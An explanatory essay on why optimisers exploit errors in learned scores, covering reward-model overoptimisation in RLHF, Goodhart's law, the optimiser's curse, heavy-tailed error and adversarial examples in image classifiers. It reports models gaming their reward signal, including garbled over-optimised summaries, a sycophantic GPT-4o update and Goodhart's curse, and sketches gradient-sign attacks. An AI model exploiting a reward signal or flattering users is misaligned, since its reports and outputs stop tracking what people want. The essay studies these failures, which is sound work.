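# Why optimisers exploit small errors in learned models in high-dimensional spaces, and the main defences

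## Learned scores, search and the reference distribution

Overoptimisation happens when a search pushes a score so high that the thing the score stands for gets worse. The problem is common in machine learning because designers often want something they cannot measure for every candidate, such as the quality of a summary or how well a protein binds to a particular molecule. They measure a sample of candidates, fit a model to the results, and search for the candidate that the model scores highest. The quality they want is the true objective (r*), the fitted score is the proxy (r), and the search procedure is the optimiser. A proxy can be accurate on almost every checked candidate and badly wrong on the one that the search returns.

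A well-documented case is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write short summaries of Reddit posts. The true objective was quality as judged by human readers, but readers can't judge every possible summary. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens with a limit of 48 per summary allows more than 10^200 possibilities. The team collected 64,832 comparisons in which a person picked the better of two summaries of the same post, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the picks. They then tuned the summariser towards high reward-model scores using reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored behaviour more likely.

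This worked well up to a point. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. The team also optimised some models much further against an earlier version of the reward model. Human ratings rose at first, then fell below the predicted ones, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The over-trained model's summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with swearing and "pls". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a greedy roommate repeat many of the same phrases.

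The team's reward models were good at scoring ordinary summaries. The larger of the two final versions agreed with labellers 70% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained model, while labellers agreed with each other 71% of the time. It also scored a summary above a copy with the people's roles swapped in 97% of cases. But the models had small, odd faults. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, adding "What should I do?" to the end of a human-written summary usually raised the smaller reward model's score. The over-trained summaries also tend to end in pleas for help, although they came from training against a different version of the reward model.

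Developers have since stopped using learned scores for some tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training recipes in which automatic checkers grade answers to mathematics and coding problems. Checkers cannot grade tone or helpfulness, so some recipes also use reward models trained on preferences. For example, the last stage of training for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 uses both.

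### Training on comparisons and on likelihood

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and makes the chance that a person prefers one response to another depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The network is usually a pretrained language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. The model turns the prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, 12,288 in GPT-3), and the final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of these.

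Only differences between scores enter the formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that adding a constant to every score therefore leaves the fit unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues had to choose a zero point by convention, and used the average score of the human-written summaries. The formula also doesn't directly constrain the scores of responses that appear in no comparison, so those scores depend on how the network generalises.

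A learned likelihood is another common kind of proxy. A language model estimates the probability of a text by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and it is trained to make the texts in its data as probable as possible. Other models estimate how likely it is that an input has some wanted property, such as an image showing a dog or a protein fluorescing. Either estimate can serve as a score to maximise, but how well it works depends heavily on which inputs it has to rank. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often the likelihood under their imitation-trained model matched a labeller's choice of summary. The rate was 54% on that model's own summaries but 47%, no better than chance, on summaries from the model tuned with human feedback.

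### What a small average error guarantees

Both kinds of training minimise an average over the distribution that produced the training data. A held-out test set normally comes from the same distribution, so a good test result shows accuracy only on that distribution. Tuning a language model against the score then shifts its output towards higher-scoring responses. Liu and colleagues point out that good prediction under the training distribution does not guarantee good behaviour under the distribution that optimisation creates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the difference in prediction quality between the two distributions the reward-model generalisation gap. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that in the standard training set-up, judging the tuned model amounts to a prediction problem in which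 the weight on each response grows exponentially with its score. Errors among top-scoring responses therefore count far more than errors elsewhere.

Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one response in 100,000, where its score is 10 points too high and higher than any correct score. The average error is 0.0001 points. About nine times in ten, a test set of 10,000 responses would contain none of the misscored responses, and the measured error would be zero.

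Errors can also be small and frequent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins in its GPT-5 series to one reward signal, which the company had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets staff audited, that signal tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was harmless, and no failing evaluation revealed it. It also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where that reward had never applied.

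### Policies, references and the distance between them

A policy is the rule or model that produces outputs, represented mathematically as a probability distribution over them. A tuned language model is a policy that assigns some probability to every possible response to a prompt. The reference distribution is one the designer trusts to produce acceptable outputs. In the summarisation work, it was the imitation-trained model from before reinforcement learning. The support of a distribution is the region where it puts non-zero probability. Language models give almost every string some tiny probability, so in practice "support" means the region where the probability is more than negligible.

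The usual measure of how far a policy π has moved from a reference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ ref) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ref(y) ), summed over all outputs y.

To calculate the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, we draw outputs from the policy, divide each output's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero when the two distributions match and infinite when the policy can produce an output that has zero probability under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a divergence of ten nats means that the policy's outputs are typically about 22,000 times likelier under the policy than under the reference.

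Best-of-n is the simplest optimiser to analyse. It draws n outputs from the reference, scores them with the proxy, and keeps the highest. (A quantiliser, a more cautious relative, picks at random from the top fraction of the reference distribution.) The n is a direct setting for optimisation pressure, and the distance it buys has a short derivation. Rank the reference's outputs by proxy score and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw has u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a position t only if all n do, which has probability t^n, so best-of-n makes an output at position u more likely by a factor of n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over best-of-n's own outputs gives

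KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 10 this is 2.30 − 0.90, or 1.40 nats. For n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao, Schulman and Hilton tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it is 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10 nats, so taking 6,000 times as many samples adds fewer than nine nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the expression is an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers state it as an equality. The true value can be far lower. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is. The derivation above assumes a smooth ranking in which no single output has a large share of the probability, but here each output has half. Where no output has probability above δ, the expression is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For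 long texts δ is tiny. If it is one in a trillion, the error for n = 60,000 is under a hundredth of a nat. For a question with one obvious short answer, the expression can be far too high.

The factor n·u^(n−1) is never larger than n, so best-of-n cannot make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the reference. This limits the damage, but only loosely when n is large. In the invented example, where one response in 100,000 has a wildly inflated score, best-of-10 returns a bad response about 0.01% of the time, while best-of-60,000 returns one 45% of the time.

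A single number can't fully describe the distance between the policy and the reference, because KL divergence depends on its direction. Exchanging the two in the formula makes the average run over the reference's outputs, including the poor ones that best-of-n almost never returns. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the bound for that direction as n − 1 − log n, which for n = 60,000 is nearly 60,000 nats, compared with 10 in the original direction.

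Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its reference than best-of-n does. The policy that produced the gymnastics summary had a KL divergence of about 250 from its reference, and best-of-n would need roughly 10^109 samples to get that far. This comparison overstates the difference in optimisation pressure, because reinforcement learning also changes the policy in ways unrelated to the score. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at equal average reward, the two methods produced summaries of similar quality, although the reinforcement learning policy was further from the reference.

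### Goodhart's law

The general warning about proxies is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone leans on it to control events. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording explains why the collapse happens, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms:

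- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the relationship seen in ordinary cases no longer holds.
- Causal: someone intervenes on the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different aims, exploits the fact that people are selecting on the proxy.

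Regressional and extremal effects most directly concern errors in learned models. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. They divide the extremal effect into two cases. In one, the model was too simple or had too little data to capture the true relationship. In the other, the relationship itself changes outside the observed range. Gao and colleagues apply the scheme to reward models and use answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model can apply that rule at lengths where it is false, which is an extremal failure. If length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be longer, selecting for length adds words without adding quality. This is a causal failure, which they expect to look much like a regressional one in experiments.

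They set the adversarial variant aside because they judged the models of 2022 too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. But the adversarial variant is hard to separate from the others. An attacker who alters an image to fool a classifier is an adversary in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, but the attack works because the classifier is wrong in a region its training data did not cover. An optimiser with no aims of its own can end up in the same region.

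All of this assumes that the human judgements are correct, but sometimes they are the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, then withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists several likely causes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Offline evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Even a reward model that predicted those clicks perfectly would have rewarded flattery wherever users did.

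## How choosing the highest score selects for error

Scores that are right on average can still mislead anyone who picks the highest one. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1, so no single estimate is biased. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because it is the one with the largest upward error. An analyst who picks that option and trusts its estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

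*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions, where analysts rank projects by estimated value. The effect is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize the most. The disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. When the options are equally good, it averages 1.03 standard deviations of the estimation error with four options, 1.54 with ten, and about 3.24 with 1,000.

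The errors don't have to be normal or independent. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that needs only unbiased estimates. Write e for an option's estimate and v for its true value. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

e(w) − v(w) ≥ e(w) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b).

The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than w's. The right-hand side averages zero, since b's estimate is unbiased and b is the best option whatever the estimates turn out to be. So the disappointment, on the left-hand side, averages at least zero.

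The effect is weaker when the options really differ. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. (Smith and Winkler's original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in their simulation, which they corrected in 2007.) Errors that all the options share also do less damage. A reward model that scores every answer three points too high picks the same answer as a perfect one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this case to argue that an error's effect depends on how it relates to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

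The optimiser's curse means that an optimiser will overestimate what its choices are worth, but not necessarily that it chooses badly, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In the three-option example, the analyst loses nothing by picking the highest-scoring option, because every option is worth the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. Suppose people train an AI to pursue a goal U that is meant to match their true values V. When the AI searches for high values of U, it is also searching for places where U is higher than V, even though it is not trying to find errors. A more capable AI searches more widely and so finds larger errors.

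Yudkowsky also pointed out that learning more may not help. An AI might treat U as an estimate of a formal target, such as "whatever human brains want" under a particular definition, and improve the estimate as it gathers evidence. If the definition is wrong and heroin satisfies it best, better evidence only makes the AI more confident in the wrong answer. But he acknowledged that nobody had convincingly worked out when the curse applies, and he noted a simple case in which choosing the highest proxy score is still the best policy.

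### How much of a high score is real

In that simple case, the proxy is U = V + X, where the true value V and the error X are independent and normally distributed. Measure each of them from its own average, and suppose a candidate has the score u. Many combinations of value and error add up to u. The probability density of the combination V = v and X = u − v is proportional to

exp( −v² / 2Var(V) − (u − v)² / 2Var(X) ).

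The exponent is quadratic in v, so among candidates with score u the true value is again normally distributed, and its average lies at the peak of this curve. At the peak the slope is zero, which means v / Var(V) = (u − v) / Var(X). Solving for v gives

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The fraction on the right is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value, and also the share of any high score that is real.

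Suppose an optimiser draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If the true value V and the error X both have a variance of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, and the best score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. On average, V makes up half of that, or 2.3. If the error variance is 9 instead, the best score averages about 10.2, but V makes up only a tenth of it, or about 1.0. The larger error more than doubles the winning score while cutting the winner's true value by more than half. If the optimiser could select on V directly, the winner's true value would average 3.24 in both cases.

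Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the expected overestimate for any number of draws. It is the standard deviation of the error, times the square root of the share of the score's variance that comes from error, times the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. For the noisier example this is 3 × √0.9 × 3.24, or about 9.2 of the 10.2 points. Arbuzov identifies this overestimate with the regressional part of best-of-n overoptimisation, the part that comes from selecting on noise.

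This kind of error makes the search inefficient, but a higher score still always means a higher expected true value, because a fixed positive fraction of the score is real. In the noisier example, a thousandfold increase in draws, from 1,000 to a million, raises the winner's expected true value only from 1.0 to 1.5. The summaries that Stiennon and colleagues over-optimised got worse, so this kind of error alone can't explain their result.

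### How more selection can do harm

An example from the AI researcher Alex Turner shows one way the true value can fall. A raffle winner chooses a prize. One prize is a book truly worth 10, which the winner estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The others are widgets truly worth 1 each, which are harder to judge, so the winner's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 4.

On average, the best-looking of 50 widgets will appear to be worth 1 + 4 × 2.25, or about 10. The table gives the chance of choosing the book, and the average true value of the chosen prize, for different numbers of widgets.

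| Widgets | Chance of choosing the book | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 8.8 |
| 50 | 53% | 5.7 |
| 500 | 3% | 1.2 |

Every estimate in the raffle is unbiased and every error is normally distributed, but the least valuable prizes have the noisiest estimates. This violates the previous calculation's assumption that the size of the error does not depend on a prize's true value.

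When error and value are independent, selecting for a high score can't do worse on average than choosing at random. Thomas and Kwa (2023) set the proof as an exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. For any fixed error x, a candidate scores above a threshold t only if its true value is above t − x. Keeping only the values above a cut-off can't lower their average. Since this is true for every x, it is true overall.

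But the advantage over random choice can disappear, depending on the tails of the error distribution. This table compares a candidate whose true value is 1 with one whose true value is 0. For three kinds of independent error, it shows how many times more likely the better candidate is to reach a given score required for selection.

| Score needed | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Exponential error (average 1) | Power-law error (chance of exceeding x falls as x^−2.5) |
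|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 43 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a candidate needs real value to reach a high score. If they are exponential, raising the score threshold doesn't change how much a candidate's value helps it reach the threshold. With heavy-tailed power-law errors, a candidate that reaches a score of 10 almost certainly did so because of one huge error, and being worth 1 instead of 0 hardly helped. Stronger selection under power-law errors therefore removes the benefit that mild selection produced.

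Thomas and Kwa call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They use the phrase for a complete loss of the gain from optimising, and unlimited harm is impossible under their assumptions. Their result requires the error to have a sufficiently heavy tail, and the true value to have a sufficiently lighter one. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, the expected true value instead rises without limit as selection gets stronger, provided that the true value itself has no upper limit. (With a co-author, they later showed that heavy-tailed error can also defeat a KL penalty, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024).)

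El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed similar cases with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal among the selected candidates rises and then levels off under exponential error. Under power-law error, it rises and then falls back to the level of a random choice. They conclude that a designer facing such errors should avoid selecting a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the designer could safely select only about the top half of the candidates, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

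Those alarming figures depend heavily on the upper limit on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also tried a goal with a power-law tail, thinner than the error's, and the harm appeared only when they selected about the top one in four million candidates. A designer who knows the correlation on ordinary candidates therefore can't tell much about how hard it is safe to optimise, unless they also know something about the tails of both the goal and the error.

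### Errors that depend on the goal

A learned model may be much better at judging some kinds of output than others, so there is little reason to expect its error to be independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, drop this convenient assumption. They still write the proxy as the goal plus an error, but allow the error and the goal to be related. They then keep a smaller and smaller fraction of the candidates with the highest proxy scores, and track the relationship between proxy and goal within that group.

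Besides the case in which the law does not apply, their classification has three regimes, and only the strong one is actively harmful:

- Benign: the proxy is imperfect, but optimising it remains useful.
- Weak: the correlation among the selected candidates shrinks to zero, and further optimisation becomes useless.
- Strong: the correlation turns negative, and further optimisation lowers the goal.

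According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation tends to stay useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and to become less useful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find that if the goal and the error are both light-tailed, dependence between them doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect. For example, if the two are jointly normal with covariance c, the fraction in the earlier formula becomes (Var(V) + c) / Var(U), which is still the same at every score. A proxy that is positively correlated with the goal therefore remains useful under any amount of selection, while a negatively correlated one is harmful under even slight selection.

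Heavy-tailed error is more dangerous. In one constructed example, the goal follows an exponential distribution and the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal among the selected candidates falls to its minimum. This is worse than choosing at random, which could not happen if the error were independent of the goal. The example shows that such harm is possible, but not how common it is.

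El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which the goal has no lower limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse, so the largest errors belong to the worst candidates. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal eventually falls without limit. A designer who measured the proxy's bias and variance separately for good, mediocre and terrible candidates would get the same values for all three.

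El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a less abstract simulation, in which a recommendation algorithm adjusts what it shows a user in response to feedback, and the user's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy represents the user's original taste correctly but underestimates the drift. Over a wide range of algorithm settings, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. They sampled 100,000 settings and picked the one with the highest proxy score, which was 61,099. Its true score was 986, while the best setting in the sample had a true score of 56,539. They call the example suggestive but not compelling evidence about real systems, which seems right for a simulation with one user and one invented feedback rule.

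Trade-offs can link the error to the goal without any randomness. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth discusses someone who values happiness and beauty equally but can measure only happiness. Because resources are limited, more of one eventually requires less of the other. Starting from 3 units of each, maximising happiness alone lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25, with no beauty left. The proxy leaves out beauty, so its error is largest where beauty is lowest, which is where maximising happiness leads. Whether the proxy does harm here depends on the starting point, since the same policy raises the total from 4 to about 4.25 when there are 2 units of each to begin with.

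### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler proposed correcting the estimates before choosing between options. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst states how the true values are likely to be distributed (the prior) and how noisy each estimate is. Bayes' rule combines these assumptions with the estimates to give each option a corrected value, and the analyst chooses the option with the highest. If the assumptions are right, the chosen option is worth its corrected value on average, however many options there are. This is because the corrected values already take every estimate into account, so learning which option came top adds no information.

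In the normal case, the formula derived above corrects a winning score of 4.6 to 2.3. If every estimate is equally noisy and has the same prior, shrinking them all doesn't change their order, so the analyst makes the same choice with more realistic expectations. If some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change the choice.

Shrinking estimates toward the prior mean works very well in the raffle. Suppose the winner's prior is that prizes are worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the winner knows how noisy each estimate is. A book that appears to be worth 10 shrinks only to 9.1, while a widget that appears to be worth 13 shrinks to 5.3. A widget would have to appear to be worth 23.5 to match the book, which happens about once in a hundred million estimates, so even among five hundred widgets, one is very unlikely to beat the book.

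Shrinking the estimates to correct for their error is a serious reply to Goodhart's curse. An optimiser that uses the correct error distribution can search any number of options without systematically overestimating the one it picks, and a company that has run thousands of similar experiments may be able to estimate that distribution well. But if the raffle winner wrongly believes that all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction shrinks them all by the same fraction, and the widgets get the highest score as often as before.

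A mistake that affects very few candidates can be just as damaging. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, as do the errors for 999 candidates in 1,000, but the errors for the rest have a standard deviation of 10. A designer who checks 200 random candidates has an 82% chance of seeing none of the noisy ones, and could reasonably conclude that all the errors have a standard deviation of 1.

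Suppose the search returns a candidate with a score of 8. The designer's correction halves the score to 4. But ordinary errors almost never produce a score that high, so the candidate is almost certainly one of the noisy ones, and its expected true value is about 0.08, roughly 50 times lower than the corrected score. The correction is accurate for nearly every candidate, but in a search over 10,000 candidates, the winner is one of the noisy ones about 95% of the time.

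Yudkowsky raised the same problem in general terms, arguing that a wide enough search will find any flaws in the prior or in the estimates of noise. Ben-Haim asks where the distributions are supposed to come from. A former analyst at GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, raised a similar objection in *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) and the discussion that followed. The analyst's example was mass deworming in places where most infections are light. GiveWell extrapolated its estimates for such places from a study in an area with much heavier infections and additional kinds of worm. It discounted the results to allow for this, but the analyst doubted that anyone could choose such discounts reliably.

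One critic replied that every method of choosing suffers from some version of the curse, and that people can specify a prior even when the evidence is poor. These are good reasons to make a rough correction, which will often be better than none. But the guarantee against disappointment holds only if the prior and the noise model are right. For a strong optimiser, they have to be right about errors so rare that an ordinary test set would probably miss them.

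Turner draws a different lesson from the raffle. Someone who knows that the top-rated plan out of a trillion is probably overrated can choose plans another way. He argues that people who care imperfectly about a brother don't ruin the brother's life, partly because they don't rate a vast number of plans and carry out the winner. Avoiding that kind of search takes much less knowledge than correcting for it, because the chooser needs to know only that the ratings become unreliable at the extremes. But best-of-n always returns the highest score it finds, so the designer has to decide when to stop sampling.

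## Why errors lie close to most points in high-dimensional spaces

An optimiser that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will select errors if it can reach them, and in a space with many dimensions it rarely has to go far. Researchers have studied this most closely in image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, usually three per pixel, so researchers can measure exactly how much a search has changed it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. An image altered this way is called an adversarial example. The procedure that alters the image is an optimiser, and the score it raises is the classifier's learned confidence in a class.

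### Small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple addition. Take a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and let a search change each input by at most e. The score rises the most if the search raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. Each change then adds e times the size of its weight, so if the weights have an average size of m, the total rise is

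e·m·n.

If the signs of the changes are random instead, their effects on the score mostly cancel, and the total averages zero. When the weights are similar in size, the variance of the total is the sum of n terms of about e²m² each, so the total is typically about e·m·√n in size. A directed change therefore moves the score about √n times as far as a random change of the same size per input.

The table compares 10 inputs with 150,528, the number of values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Every weight has size 1, the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the search changes each input by 0.01.

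| | 10 inputs | 150,528 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of ordinary scores | 3.2 | 388 |
| Typical shift from random signs | 0.03 | 3.9 |
| Shift along the weights' signs | 0.1 | 1,505 |

With ten inputs, the directed change moves the score by 3% of a standard deviation, which would rarely affect a decision. With 150,528 inputs, the same change to each input moves the score by almost four standard deviations, enough to make an average image score higher than 99.99% of ordinary images. The random change moves the score by 1% of a standard deviation in both cases, so a designer who tests with random noise would see nothing wrong with either model.

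Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect in a model that is a weighted sum, a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images. After they moved each pixel by a quarter of its range in the direction of the weights' signs, it misclassified 99%, although people can still read such digits easily. They argued that neural networks have the same weakness because designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train. For a network, they used the signs of the gradient, which describes how the output changes with each input. A single step in the direction of those signs made one digit-recognition network misclassify 89% of its test images. Training a network on images with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate between 86% and 90%.

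Any large enough change in roughly the direction of the gradient will produce an error. The errors therefore fill wide regions instead of isolated pockets, and an optimiser can find them without following the gradient exactly.

The same arithmetic applies to a reward model's final layer, which is also a weighted sum. If a search could shift each of 12,288 independent features by 1% of its standard deviation, in whichever direction raises the score, the score would rise by about 1.1 of its own standard deviations. But a language model can only choose words, and each word changes many features at once, so a text optimiser has much less freedom than someone editing pixels.

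Deep networks are also less linear than this argument assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the assumption in networks that are exactly linear within each region of their input space. Goodfellow and colleagues' account implies that an image and its adversarial version should share a region. In practice they lay in different regions, and the network was much less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The success of the single-step attack shows that small changes can still add up in a nonlinear function, but the formula e·m·n cannot predict the size of the effect in a deep network.

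### Rare errors near almost every point

Small changes in many dimensions can add up to a large change in a model's score. Geometry gives a separate reason to expect errors close to most inputs, even in a model that almost never makes one. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial task with a known right answer. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to identify which sphere the point is on.

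A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 10 million new random points from each sphere. However, a search starting from random points did find errors. At each step, the search moved the point in the direction that most worsened the network's answer, then put it back on its sphere. On the inner sphere, the errors were an average of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore much closer to an error than to any other point in a large sample.

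These errors lay on the spheres that all the training and test points came from, so a defence that only keeps a search on the data surface would not exclude them. Choosing points from the surface at random is much safer, since 20 million random draws hit no errors, while a directed search found them within 1,000 steps.

Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit that applies to every possible model of this task. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

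Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. (Their Theorem 5.1 gives the limit only up to a constant factor, but this approximation closely matched their simulations.)

The proof considers the arrangement that puts the errors as far as possible from everything else. By an older theorem in geometry, this is a single round cap around a pole. The squared coordinates of a point on the sphere add up to 1, so each one averages 1/n, and a single coordinate is typically about 1/√n from zero. Almost all of the sphere therefore lies close to the equator, whichever pole we choose. A cap that contains 1% of the sphere starts only 2.33/√n above the equator, so a typical point is about that far from the cap.

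For an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.74 in 10 dimensions and 0.10 in 500. Reducing the error rate raises the limit only slowly. In 500 dimensions, making the error rate 100,000 times lower, or one in 10 million, raises the limit only to 0.23.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data, and measured them during training. The errors were always about as far from typical points as the theorem allows. On this task, then, moving the errors further away required making far fewer of them, because rearranging the same number would have gained little.

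A simpler network shows that a model can be nearly perfect on random points with most of its parameters wrong. It takes a point's coordinates z along 500 perpendicular axes, calculates α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² using learned parameters α, and classifies the point as "outer sphere" if the sum is above 1. It is right everywhere only if every α is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the α values were outside that range. The paper is inconsistent about the details. Its text gives 325 wrong values and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. Either error rate is far too low for any random test to detect.

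The wrong values have little effect on random points because a random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so values that are too high offset values that are too low. When a point lies along a single axis with a wrong value, nothing offsets the error. If α is 1.2 on that axis, the sum for a point there on the inner sphere is 1.2, and the network classifies the point as being on the outer sphere.

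The same network learned a perfect solution when it had unlimited fresh data, so the errors weren't inevitable. But average loss is a poor measure of the worst case. When Gilmer and colleagues initialised the network with every α correct and then trained it, the average loss fell, yet adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps.

### Real images are not spread evenly

Real images do not cover a sphere evenly, so results for a sphere may not apply to them. Images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and most arrangements of pixels don't form a recognisable image. Gilmer and colleagues tested how much this matters on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They placed an artificial error region far out along a direction in which the digits vary a lot. The region contained 1% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the region was 6.59. A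 real network with a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, had errors only 1.3 away.

The geometry of the digits therefore did not force the network's errors to be so close. Other researchers had also made classifiers harder to fool without reducing their ordinary error rate. On the spheres, this would be impossible for a network already at the theorem's limit.

An error region can also be very close to the data if it lies along a direction in which images hardly vary. One such region in the MNIST study contained only 0.01% of the digits, but its average distance from the digits was 0.084. This fits the suggestion in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) that a classifier's boundary can tilt until it runs close to the data along such directions. The tilt hardly reduces ordinary accuracy, because few natural images lie on the wrong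 side of the boundary.

Ali Shafahi and co-authors proved a more general result for inputs in a cube, where every value lies between 0 and 1, as pixel values do. Suppose a classifier assigns less than half the cube to a class. Then the chance that it misclassifies an input from that class, or gives a different answer somewhere within distance ε, is at least

1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest probability density of the class. If ten classes each filled a tenth of the cube evenly, U would be 10, and at least 93% of inputs would be wrong already or within a distance of 1 of a different answer. In an image with 150,528 values, a distance of 1 means a typical change of 0.0026 per value, which is less than the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

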